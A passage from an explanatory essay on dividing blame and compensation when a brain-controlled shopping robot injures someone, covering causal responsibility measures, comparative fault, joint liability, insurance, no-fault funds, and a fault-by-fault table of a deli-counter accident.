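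The two measures can also give the same result. Suppose the user orders the robot to push through the queue, and its software would have made it do so anyway. Either mistake would be enough on its own to make the robot push through.

| What the injury needs | Chockler and Halpern's measure, for each party | Shapley value, for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either mistake | 1/2 | 1/2 |

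Shapley values always add up to the total, as shares of a bill should, but they depend on how we count the parties. If one firm made the interface and another made the robot, and the injury required mistakes by both firms and the user, each party's Shapley value would be one third. The user's share would fall from a half to a third even though she had done the same thing.

Neither measure distinguishes a mistake from an innocent action. The customer wouldn't have broken his hip if he had stayed at home, so if we include his decision to go shopping, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives him a score of 1 as well. The scores also wouldn't change if the designer had assured the user in writing that the robot avoids people, though the user would then have had good reason to leave that limit out.

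Causal measures are still useful for preventing the next accident. If an injury requires both mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, but if either mistake alone can cause the injury, preventing it requires correcting both. Fault, however, depends on what each party knew and could fairly be expected to do.

### Dividing the compensation

Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the fault. Suppose the man with the broken hip had seen the robot coming and stepped in front of it to film. His loss is €50,000. The court assigns most of the fault to the designer for selling a shopping robot that didn't avoid people. It assigns a smaller share to the user for giving no thought to the crowd, and a slight share to the man for getting in the way.

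| Party | Share of fault | Amount borne |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 70% | €35,000 |
| User | 20% | €10,000 |
| Injured man | 10% | €5,000 |

The man receives €45,000. A judge or jury sets the percentages by judgment, comparing how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the injury, and another court might have chosen 60, 30 and 10. The percentages apply only to the money, so they don't mean that the user deserves a fifth of the blame.

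If the user has no money, the man's compensation depends on whether the designer and the user are jointly liable. If each owes only its own share, he gets €35,000 from the designer and loses the rest. If they are jointly liable, he can collect the full €45,000 from the designer, which can then try to recover €10,000 from the user. Joint liability seems fairer to him, because he didn't choose to deal with someone who couldn't pay. European product liability law is similar in that a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to a user's mistake.

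The user may also be the victim. If the robot runs over her foot, causing a loss of €10,000, and she was 40 percent at fault, she recovers €6,000. If she was 60 percent at fault, she recovers €4,000 where damages are simply reduced by her share of the fault, but nothing in many American states, which bar claims by people who were mostly at fault.

Deciding who is responsible takes time and lawyers. Insurance can pay the victim sooner and spread the cost. If 10,000 robots cause five injuries a year and each injury costs €50,000, the total is €250,000, or €25 per robot per year. Most users could afford that, but a single bill for €50,000 could ruin one of them.

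It also matters who buys the insurance. Suppose a better sensor costs €10 a robot each year and prevents four of the five injuries, which saves €20 a robot. If the designer pays the premiums, it has good reason to install the sensor. If users pay them, the designer gains only if buyers notice the difference and choose the safer robot. But charging users more after an accident gives them a reason to keep an erratic robot out of crowds. A sensible arrangement might be for the designer to insure every robot, paying extra for users who ignore its warnings, and for the insurer to recover money from anyone who was reckless.

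New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for treatment and part of the lost earnings of people injured in accidents, whoever was at fault. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation for those injuries. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* proposes a narrower guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, to cover claims that are extremely hard or impossible to win in court. For brain-controlled robots, these claims could include accidents where nobody can tell whether the user or the decoder gave the command.

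A fund can make people less careful if they think somebody else will always pay. It can also leave the victim without an explanation, since nobody has to prove anything. So it would be wise to require designers who join the fund to hand over their logs and repair any faults. Prosecutors could still pursue a user who sent her robot to hurt someone, and other people could still blame her.

### The deli case, fault by fault

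In each row of the table, the robot injures a customer at the deli counter. The first six rows follow the list of faults between brain and robot. In these rows, the designer sold the robot for use in busy shops, and the user had no warning of the problem unless the row mentions one. Every designer in the table also has to explain the accident and repair whatever it can.

| What happened | What the user owes | What the designer owes | Which proposals disagree |
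|---|---|---|---|
| **Unintended trigger.** An unwanted image of pushing through the queue sets the robot moving. | No blame. She should report it and stop using the robot near people. | Compensation. Blame too, if it let such a weak signal move the robot. | The owner proposal makes the user pay. The product proposal makes the designer pay. The control proposal excuses her. |
| **Misread goal.** She commands "wait" and the decoder reads "go". | No blame, but a share if she knew the decoder confused the two. | Compensation. Blame too, if ordinary testing would have revealed the confusion. | The owner proposal opposes the product and control proposals. |
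| **Plan taken for a command.** She means to send the robot forward once the queue has gone, but it leaves at once. | Usually no blame. More care if it has happened before. | Compensation. Blame too, if a separate start signal was practical. | The control proposal is unclear, because she formed the plan but didn't start the movement. The owner and product proposals disagree about who pays. |
| **Incomplete goal.** She asks for ham, and neither she nor the software rules out driving through people. | Some blame if she should have doubted that the robot avoids people, and then a share of the compensation. | Most of the blame and most of the compensation. | The owner proposal points to her and the product proposal to the designer. The joint-action proposal points to both. |
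| **Faulty execution.** The robot tries to stop, but its brakes fail. | No blame, unless she neglected maintenance she had agreed to do. | Compensation. Blame too, if it could have prevented the failure. | The owner proposal makes her pay first. The others look to the designer. |
| **Unforeseeable surroundings.** A shelf collapses and throws the customer into the robot's path. | No blame. She should help to establish what happened. | No blame, and no compensation if the robot wasn't defective. | A strict owner proposal makes her pay. Under the other proposals, the customer may get nothing from either of them. |
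| **Intended harm.** She sends the robot to ram a rival in the queue. | Full blame, punishment and compensation. | Some blame if it could easily have made the robot refuse. | All hold her responsible. They may disagree about whether the designer shares the cost. |
| **Safeguard switched off.** She turns off the limit on approaching people because it makes the robot slow. | Serious blame, probably for recklessness, and most of the compensation. | A share if it made the limit too easy to turn off or didn't explain the danger. | The product proposal, taken literally, makes the designer pay because she didn't intend the injury. The others hold her responsible. |

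The proposals disagree most often about who should pay, and much less about who behaved badly. Someone can want owners to pay for everything their robots do without thinking that a user whose brakes failed is a bad person. This allows a compromise in which an insurer pays the customer immediately and people argue about fault afterwards.

The collapsing shelf is the hardest case for the customer. The robot wasn't defective and the user wasn't careless, so the customer may have no claim against the designer or the user. He might have one against the shop if its staff put the shelf up badly. Otherwise he bears the loss, unless insurance or a no-fault fund covers it. We can accept that nobody may be to blame in this case, but it would be harsh to make him pay for a hip operation he needs because of a stranger's errand.

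Of all the rows in the table, the incomplete goal is the one where the division of responsibility depends most on the facts. If the designer had advertised the robot as safe in crowds, the user may owe nothing. If the robot had already knocked over two visitors in her kitchen, she might deserve as much blame as the designer, and a court might make her pay a much larger share of the damages.

Switching off a safeguard isn't always reckless. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes within three metres can't reach a busy deli counter. If the designer offers only that setting or no limit, a paralysed user who wants to do her own shopping has two poor options. She is still wrong to send a robot with no limit into a crowd, but the designer should have offered something in between, such as moving slowly and stopping half a metre away. She would have a much weaker excuse if that setting had existed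 and she had turned it off to save two minutes.

More than one row can apply to the same accident. For example, the decoder might misread "wait" as "go" on a robot that also lacks a limit on approaching people. Somebody else might also have interfered. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* mentions the worry that a hacker could take over a BCI and act through it. The hacker would be to blame, as the user is for harm she intends. But the designer might share the cost if it left the robot's wireless connection unprotected, and so might the user if she ignored three requests to install the security update.
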